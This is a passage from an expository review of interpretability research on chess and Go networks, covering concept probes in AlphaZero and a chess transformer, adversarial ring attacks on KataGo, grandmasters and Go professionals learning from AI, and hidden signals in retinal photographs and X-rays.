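Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that the network compares rival plans, though they had low confidence in this result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later studied the network's connections in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) and found a way for it to choose between routes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square, and 59 of them store planned paths. Some connections extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations that travel back along a path and erase it if it leads to a dead end. If two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

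Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also used their description of the network to improve it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

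Much of the network's method was familiar, but the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, so the explanation is still partial. Much of the planning also happens over several moves rather than in a single forward pass, although both groups found signs of planning in a ResNet, a type of network that carries nothing over between moves. These experiments show that training can produce planning. They didn't compare the networks with expert players, so they don't show that planning is why a machine outperforms people.

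### How much look-ahead explains

In tactical chess positions, some of what looks like Leela's intuition is calculation a player would recognise, such as a sacrifice followed by a forced capture and checkmate. This favours the computation account for those positions. But a grandmaster can also calculate seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, when the replies are forced, so the network's advantage over people there would have to come from calculating faster or more reliably. Even a short look-ahead in each forward pass could also add up when a search outside the network evaluates many positions.

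Quiet positions are harder to study this way. They often have several reasonable moves and no forced continuation, so a researcher doesn't know which future square to patch or which third move a probe should predict. If Leela pushes a pawn on the edge of the board in such a position, the move might come from a short calculation, a familiar idea such as gaining space, or a concept that human players don't have. The overridden puzzles suggest that learned preferences can outweigh look-ahead even when it has found a checkmate. Those preferences may well have more influence when there is no checkmate to find.

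## Which human concepts are found inside the networks

To tell whether a quiet pawn move comes from a familiar idea or an unfamiliar one, a researcher first has to know which familiar ideas the network encodes. McGrath and colleagues drew up a list of about 200 human chess concepts and probed AlphaZero's network for them. (The list counts some concepts several times, with separate entries for each player and for the middlegame and endgame.)

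### How the probes worked

The study repeats the bishop-pair experiment thousands of times with different concepts, layers and versions of the network:

1. Take positions from human games and have a program calculate the value of one concept in each. Ninety-three of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written rules for scoring things like mobility, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116, many of them for simple facts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once.
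2. Fit a probe to the 16,384 activations at the end of one layer, using between 50,000 and 100,000 positions, and score it on a separate set.
3. Repeat for every layer, and for copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

For a concept with a numerical value, the probe minimises

(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here N is the number of positions, zₙ the activations for position n, cₙ the concept's value in that position, w the probe's weights and b a constant. The first part is the average squared error. The second part is a penalty, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights might compute relationships itself instead of finding ones the network had already computed. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe turns its weighted sum into a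 probability.

The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For a yes-or-no concept, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues used the untrained network as a control, along with the raw board and random targets. Even its random weights spread the board's information over many more numbers, which alone might make a concept easier to extract.

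### What AlphaZero's network encodes

Many of the concepts appear at about the same time in training. Their scores stay low in every layer until around 32,000 training steps, then rise quickly. In the trained network, they typically climb over the first ten layers and then level off. From 64,000 steps onwards, Stockfish's total evaluation, which combines all its formulas, reaches an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. A probe can also detect whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy improves throughout the network. A second training run produced similar results.

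Some concepts were hard to find. One was the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's bishop, which chess players care about because such pawns block the bishop. Its score was low even in the best layer, and a few other concepts scored close to zero in every layer. Most of these failures involve pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty on weights may be partly responsible, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to track them.

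In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for material imbalance (for example, two bishops against a bishop and a knight) peak in an early layer and drop sharply later. The networks may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or their later layers may store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange, when one queen has been captured and the other is about to be. This ordinary difference in when positions are evaluated explains why the network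 disagrees with the human formula.

### From human concepts to the network's judgement

These probes predict human concepts from the network. To find out how far human concepts explain the network's judgement, researchers have to go in the other direction and predict its output from the concepts. McGrath and colleagues did this for the value output v, which runs from −1 to 1, using

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

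where c is a list of concept values for a position and tanh squeezes the weighted sum into the same range as v.

When the list contained only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, after about 128,000 training steps the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material became important first, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance ended up with almost no weight. The study's preprint describes space as emerging late, but the journal version reports a statistically significant weight for it after only 2,000 steps.

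Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, gave a similar account after looking at games between versions of AlphaZero, before he saw the other results. The version with 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the version with 16,000, and Kramnik thought this was because the weaker version had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth. He thought the main difference between the versions with 32,000 and 64,000 steps was king safety.

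This shows that AlphaZero's judgement depends on familiar concepts, but not how much of it they explain, because a concept can have a reliably non-zero weight in a model that predicts v badly. The study's main text gives the weights but omits the share of the variation in v that the six concepts account for.

The r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's evaluation doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's estimate that evaluation explains. Suppose AlphaZero's estimate were the sum of Stockfish's score and an unrelated score that no human has thought of, and that the two varied equally. If the network stored them separately, a probe could recover Stockfish's score perfectly, with an r² of 1, even though that score explained only half of the variation in AlphaZero's estimates.

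McGrath and colleagues also examined the activations without starting from a list of concepts. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a small set of patterns that add up to roughly the original activations. They extracted 36 patterns from each of 20 layers, or 720 in total. Some were easy to interpret. One in the third layer seems to represent the number of the opponent's pieces that can move to each square. Most in the later layers remain unexplained.

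Those late patterns might be unfamiliar concepts or artefacts of the method. If the true number of patterns in a layer isn't 36, for example, the method may split one meaningful pattern into several meaningless ones. The scores for most human concepts also stop rising after the tenth layer, so the later layers must be doing something that the list doesn't cover. They could simply be choosing between moves. Schut and colleagues later developed a way to look for concepts that people lack.

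### A transformer in which human concepts fade

In a more recent paper, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from a fall in probe scores. They probed the 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to imitate Stockfish, looking for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a pawn protects the knight). The positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts had labelled by theme.

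Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers. In the early layers, their probes recognised themes with up to about 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would achieve 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers move towards "alien representations", and that the representations the network uses to win games diverge from human thinking.

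They also tested the probes on Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The table gives the accuracy of two kinds of probe, both fitted to standard chess positions.

| Theme | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
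| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as 10–20% and take it as evidence that the network has memorised patterns instead of understanding the themes. But across their three probes, the falls range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. The Chess960 set contains only 240 positions, 40 for each theme. If the test for each theme used its 40 positions and 40 others, an accuracy of 72% would have a standard error of about 5 points. Accuracy fell for every theme, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Part of the decline may come from the probes, since a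 probe fitted to standard positions can learn clues that are less useful when the pieces start elsewhere.

### Does fading mean drifting away?

A simpler explanation for the decline across layers is that the transformer only has to output an estimate of how good one candidate move is. Once the network has taken a knight outpost into account, its late layers no longer need to record that the outpost exists. A person who adds up the advantages and disadvantages of a move and writes down only the total also loses the individual items, so the decline need not mean that the late layers represent the position in an alien way.

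AlphaZero's network gives some support to this explanation. Its last layer has to supply probabilities for all the legal moves as well as a value, so information about the whole board is more useful there. Probe accuracy for most of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues tested levelled off in the late layers, although it fell for a few, such as threats.

The high scores in the early layers may also partly reflect the chosen move rather than the network's analysis of the board. Two of the three probes, the concept vector and logistic regression, read only the activations at the input token for that move. If the move pushes the g-pawn, that alone strongly suggests that the theme is "advancing the f, g or h pawns", so a probe could do well in layer 2 before the network had analysed much of the board. A probe given only the move and the raw position would show how much of the 85% comes from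 such clues, but Lomasov and colleagues report neither this baseline nor one for an untrained network.

The third probe, a small neural network, reads the activations for all 79 input tokens, so it might have found themes that the network being probed had moved from one token to another. In principle it could have matched logistic regression by ignoring every token except the move. Yet it did worse on standard positions for all six themes, with accuracies between 57% and 67%, so its low scores must come partly from the way it learned. The drop in its accuracy in the later layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers no longer represent the themes.

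The researchers also didn't test what the late activations do. Most of the playing strength in Leela's network appears in the last few layers, so it would be very interesting if those layers used concepts that people lack. The six themes can't show that, because they are a tiny part of what a chess player knows, and a late layer with no trace of an outpost might still encode that the move wins a bishop.

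### Why a probe cannot settle the question

A network may not use a concept that a probe can find in it. Material imbalance is a likely example, at least for AlphaZero's value output. Probes can read it from the early layers, but it gets almost no weight in predicting the value and has disappeared by the last layer. McGrath and colleagues add that a probe may have found something that is only correlated with the concept. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two are also correlated there.

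A probe can also miss a concept that the network represents. Suppose that two activations are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of each other, and that the concept is present exactly when they match. The two activations together determine whether the concept is present, but a weighted sum of them predicts it with an r² of 0. McGrath and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which the network marks the square of a queen that can be captured. A probe with few non-zero weights might cover only the squares where queens can most often be captured and miss the concept on other squares.

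A partial score is also hard to interpret, particularly if the concept involves a judgement. Stockfish's value for threats depends on which threats are present and how much each one matters. A network could detect every threat and still get a partial score because it weights them differently from Stockfish.

Whatever human concepts don't explain in a network could be noise. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the four networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave about 90% of their probability to a knight move known as the Berlin defence. The other two gave it less than 8% and favoured a pawn move that grandmasters consider equally good. Someone who had studied only one of these networks might have mistaken its strong preference for a discovery about chess.

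Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by comparing simple probes with more flexible ones at every layer, using the same baselines throughout. They could also change the activations that seem to encode a concept and see whether the network's choice changes as expected. Changing the board position instead can alter two concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids this problem, but it may produce a combination of activations that no real position would, and the network's response to it may be uninformative.

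Researchers could also divide up the part of the value output that known concepts don't explain. Suppose a weighted sum of known concepts explains 80% of the variation in a network's estimates, and a model that can combine the same concepts in any way explains 90% (both figures are invented). The extra 10 points come from unusual combinations of familiar concepts. If a second network, trained from a different random start, shares half of the remaining 10 points, then at least 5 points aren't accidents of a single training run. Those 5 points could come from a new concept, a familiar one missing from the list, look-ahead inside the network, or a mistake that both networks make.

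### A concept that Go programs lack

Strong Go programs share such a mistake, involving a concept that human beginners can learn. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, badly misjudges groups that form a ring.

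Researchers trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The adversary could run KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

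The table shows how the adversary did as KataGo searched more. A visit corresponds to one simulation in AlphaZero's search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More calculation helped, but even 10 million visits didn't solve the problem, probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so most of the lines it examines end in an estimate with the same error.

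The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which he gave it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players have used the trick against several other Go programs.

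This difference in representation makes the machine worse. If a probe failed to find the human idea of a ring in KataGo's network, that would not by itself show that the network had replaced the idea with something better. KataGo beats professionals despite this gap, so its advantage must come from other things it has learned or from its search.

The concept may not be entirely missing. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed only by one stone, which completed a ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels (sets of activations that cover the whole board) differed strongly in layer 26. Some part of the network therefore responds to the completed ring, or to something that accompanies it, even though KataGo misjudges the group. Training against the trick changed the same channels in a similar way. Patching these channels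 would test whether they cause the error.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

Extra training made KataGo resistant to the original adversary. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network with 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

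In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested KataGo after another year of this training. A new adversary that built larger, more oblong rings won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, which used 65,536 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, but the last adversary won 42% of its games against the final version of KataGo, which again had 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately, won 81% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits but only 4% when it had 4,096, so search was a much better defence against some versions of the trick than others. People find the differences between these rings subtle and can defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds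 of ring without learning the general idea.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the cause might be the network's design, which combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary even with twice as many. They now suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that practises only against copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works against those copies, and training may then do little to make it explore the positions in which that method fails.

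## Whether experts can learn concepts taken from a model

People have the concept of a ring, which KataGo apparently lacks. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero's chess network has and people lack, then tested whether grandmasters could learn the ones they found. They started from the moves AlphaZero chose. McGrath and colleagues had earlier probed for a list of human concepts, a method that can't find concepts outside the list.

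A concept here is a unit of knowledge that leaves out irrelevant information and is useful, meaning that whoever learns it gets better at some task. Someone who has learned what a beak is, for example, can point one out on a bird they have never seen.

### Finding a concept without a label

Like a probe, the method looks for a weighted sum of activations that is high when a concept is present. But instead of labelled positions, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search:

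1. Take two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and pick positions where their policy networks prefer different moves. These positions probably call for something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. Run the search on each position. Keep the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and some lines that it rated lower or visited less. Ignore pairs of lines that it considers about equally good, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.
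3. Run the network on every position along these lines and record the activations at one layer.
4. Find the sparsest set of weights that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones.

For one chosen line and one rejected line, the last step is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected lines, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁ pushes most of the weights to zero, as the penalty did in the probes.

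Suppose a layer has only three activations. The table uses invented numbers to show how much higher each one is in the chosen line than in the rejected line.

| | Activation A | Activation B | Activation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| After the second move | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Only B is higher in the chosen line both times, so a weight on B alone is enough. Weights of zero would also satisfy the formula as written, so the calculation needs a minimum difference between the two scores. If that minimum is 1, the best solution gives B a weight of 0.5 and gives A and C a weight of 0.

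When a line is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also compare the chosen line with lines that branch off from it one or more moves later. These comparisons add conditions, which makes v less likely to mix several concepts.

Even so, the method can produce a list of weights that doesn't represent a concept. Layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 activations, but a line of ten moves supplies only about 50 comparisons. With so many weights to adjust, some combination will almost always satisfy the conditions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates represent known ideas or apply to only one position, so they put the candidates through two filters.

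### Can another network learn it?

The first filter tests whether a weaker network, the student, can learn the concept from examples. The examples, or *prototypes*, are other positions in which the same weights score AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. The student is a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in training. Schut and colleagues chose the latest copy whose preferred move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of the test positions, so that it could play chess but would not yet have learned the concept. They report that choosing students this way removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

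The student trained on some of the prototypes until its move probabilities resembled the finished network's, and was then tested on prototypes it hadn't seen. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. For the concepts that Schut and colleagues illustrate, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of AlphaZero's normal training would have.

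Students that studied prototypes also did better on the random positions than students that trained on random positions. They therefore learned more than one narrow idea from the prototypes, which may simply be good examples of strong play.

### Is it new to people?

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. For example, if one activation is always twice another, the two supply only one direction.

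At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269, and those from the grandmasters' games had a rank of 7,857. At layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The rank of the raw boards was slightly lower for AlphaZero (728) than for the grandmasters (730), so a wider variety of board positions doesn't seem to explain the difference. But a higher rank shows only that the activations vary in more ways, and some of this variation may be useless for choosing a move.

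To test a single concept, the researchers tried to rebuild its weights from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = error using the grandmasters' games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this value was positive for every number of directions tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first one. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both.

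This test compares games, which only partly reflect what players know. Grandmasters know that promoting a pawn to a knight can be better than promoting it to a queen, but they rarely get the chance, so a known idea like this could pass as new. An unknown idea could also fail the test if the positions that call for it are common in human games. The candidate concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so they are probably easier to rebuild from those games than from human ones. Concepts that pass the test are more likely to be new to people, but confirming this requires testing people.

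### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, the players tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The players also wrote down their thoughts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words.

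| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first-phase puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings the piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. In the line it calculated, Black pushes a pawn to h6 and the bishop retreats to e3, the grandmaster's square. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6, which weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. Schut and colleagues say that White is still better with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

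Strong players know that provoking a weakness can be useful and that an exposed king is dangerous, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmasters. They described some of its moves as "something new" and "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They found statistical links between the concept and the known concepts of space and recapturing material, but they still couldn't define it, so the player may have learned something that nobody can yet name.

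### How much the scores show

All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve in one of 16 studies on average. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the scores for the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Eight scores rose and two fell, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, and even the least variable set of changes that fits these results gives a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker. Schut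 and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept.

The study assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so the third-phase puzzles weren't systematically easier. But each player had only about 12 puzzles in each phase, so one set could still have been easier by chance.

A bigger problem is that the human players had no comparison group, so they may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. That is plausible, but the student networks were tested better, because some of them studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison.

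The scoring also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. If some puzzles had a second good move, as the Ruy Lopez does, the players may have learned which of the good moves AlphaZero chooses, as well as how to play better.

The lessons consisted of lines from a search, so the players may have learned from AlphaZero's calculation without learning a new concept. The queen sacrifice comes at the end of 11 moves, counting each side's moves separately. A player who studies it learns that a particular trick works, much as a student network is trained on the results of a search. But the lines for the old puzzles wouldn't solve the new ones. To do better on those, a player had to recognise a similar opportunity or know which continuations were worth calculating, and both are closer to knowledge than to speed.

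### Familiar ideas with different weights

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board, though they don't claim that its ideas are wholly foreign to chess. In another of their examples, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to begin regrouping on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

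Suppose a player and a program judge a sacrifice by the same two features, material and the exposure of the enemy king. The sacrifice gives up three points of material and exposes the king by four units on an invented scale. The player counts each unit as half a point and rejects the sacrifice as a net loss of one point. The program plays it because it weights each unit at a full point, which makes the sacrifice a net gain of one.

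This case doesn't fit neatly under either unfamiliar representations or more computation. The player could search further with the old weights and still reject the sacrifice, unless the search reached the point where the attack succeeds. In the lens model equation, this would be a difference in weights, like the one that accounted for most of the gap between Goldberg's psychologists and the best formula.

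The weight AlphaZero gives to factors such as an exposed king seems to depend on the position, since one pawn move decides whether the queen sacrifice wins or loses. If it gave exposed kings twice as much weight in every position, a coach could explain its advantage in a sentence. But if the weight varies, the network must have some way to determine how much each factor matters in a given position. That could itself be a concept that only the machine has, even if every factor has a familiar name.

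Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero's decisions depend on the concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted. A researcher could remove the direction for one of these concepts from the activations and check whether the network still chooses the bishop move to g5. If it did, the prototypes might be useful lessons without showing how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's lead over grandmasters comes from such concepts. It looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, choose different moves, and it measured the players' success on puzzles. Nobody tested whether the players won more games afterwards.

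### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for years, so their games provide a much larger test, though a less controlled one. Their results against one another can't show whether the whole profession has improved, because every win for one player is a loss for another. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, therefore compared each player's move with the move an AI program would have chosen:

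gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would lead to a 55% chance and the player's move to a 52% chance, the gap is 3 percentage points. Shin and colleagues calculated this gap for about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The average gap was 3.49 points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the average.

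Go players got access to superhuman play in two stages. From March 2016 they could study AlphaGo's games, which showed only its moves. From October 2017 they could run open-source programs such as Leela Zero, which also showed an estimated chance of winning in any position and the program's reply to any alternative move. Shin and colleagues found that players' decisions improved after the second stage but not meaningfully after the first. The researchers conclude that people learn more when they can see an AI program's reasoning as well as its actions.

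But the open-source programs also let players analyze any position, including mistakes from their own games, instead of relying on the games AlphaGo's developers had released. By then, players had also had another year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. The programs' "reasoning" consisted of evaluations and continuations, like the lines that the chess grandmasters studied, so players still had to work out any general idea for themselves.

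*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a similar pattern that Choi and colleagues found in Go. The quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program appeared, which the review dates to early 2017. Decision quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

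The review also describes a natural experiment with a comparison group, which the grandmaster study lacked. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the open-source program, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it less likely that the whole profession was improving for some unrelated reason. But soldiers may also have had less time to practise, which could have limited their improvement with or without the program.

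### Memorised moves or better understanding

A smaller gap doesn't prove that a player understands more. Shin and colleagues showed that the same measure could detect a professional who had cheated in a match by using an AI program. A cheat can play excellent moves without learning anything, and an honest player can do something similar by memorising a program's openings beforehand.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises this possibility for professional Go players as a group. It cites research that replayed 300 years of human games and found that players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The match rate has risen steeply since 2017, when such a program became public, perhaps because players copy its moves and then keep using them.

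Players were moving towards the program's choices long before it existed, so people must have been able to find at least some of them without it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* likewise notes that recent changes in Go openings look less "alien" in historical context. It adds that games are still a rare example of machine-discovered strategies influencing how people solve problems.

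*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a marked increase in opening innovation, along with better moves, in human games from 2018 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Shin and colleagues in which more novel play accompanied better decisions, and interprets this as a sign that AI helped players devise their own strategies.

But a player can make a novel move by copying a program. If a program recommends an opening move that no professional has played, the first person to copy it will play a novel and probably very good move. To show that players had learned something more general, researchers would need to look at new moves that the program hadn't recommended to anyone, or at positions that no player could have prepared for.

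Smaller gaps between Go players and the program in unfamiliar middle-game positions would be much better evidence of understanding than improvement in the opening. A player who had only memorised openings would improve early in the game and then make the usual mistakes. Games in Shin and colleagues' data lasted 216 moves on average, and memorised sequences run out well before the end. The gap is also largest in the middle, which Shin and colleagues attribute to the many groups of stones fighting one another by then.

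Even if players have learned general ideas from programs, they are still much weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, almost 1,300 points below AlphaGo Zero's. Taken at face value, this gap means that the best human player would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Without its search, AlphaGo Zero's own rating dropped by more than this gap. Much of what players still lack may therefore be calculation during the game, which they can't acquire by studying a program's moves.

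## Signals in medical images that doctors do not see

A Go player and a Go program have the same information about the board. Doctors and neural networks also work from the same medical images, but some images contain information that no doctor had thought to look for, such as a patient's sex in a photograph of the back of the eye.

Studies of these signals usually report the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

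### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photographs show the retina's blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from a screening service for diabetic eye disease. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups. In the British group, the networks estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age.

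The networks were much worse at some other predictions. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the estimates of body mass index were only slightly better than guessing the average. For heart attacks and similar events in the next five years, the AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard risk calculator, and 0.66 for age alone. The networks had found information in the photographs that nobody expected, but they didn't predict these events better than SCORE.

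Poplin and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2018. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated its result on predicting sex. Other groups did so in 2021, with lower accuracy. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 for a model trained on 84,743 photographs. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUC of 0.80 for photographs from a mixed group of eye patients and 0.90 for three-dimensional scans of the retina.

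Poplin and colleagues also made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's prediction. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. But they came from smaller networks trained separately for this purpose, so the main network may have used other regions. Attention maps also show only where the information is, not whether the disc's size, colour or shape matters.

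Ophthalmologists had no reason to learn to identify a patient's sex from an image of the eye, because the patient's file already records it. The comparison is therefore between a network trained on the task and experts who had never practised it.

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category, not a measure of genetic ancestry. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for each group was between 0.97 and 0.99. It was between 0.91 and 0.98 when they tested a network trained on one collection on another. The AUC for mammograms was 0.81.

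Radiologists widely believe that they can't identify race from such images. Gichoya and colleagues report this belief but didn't test any radiologists.

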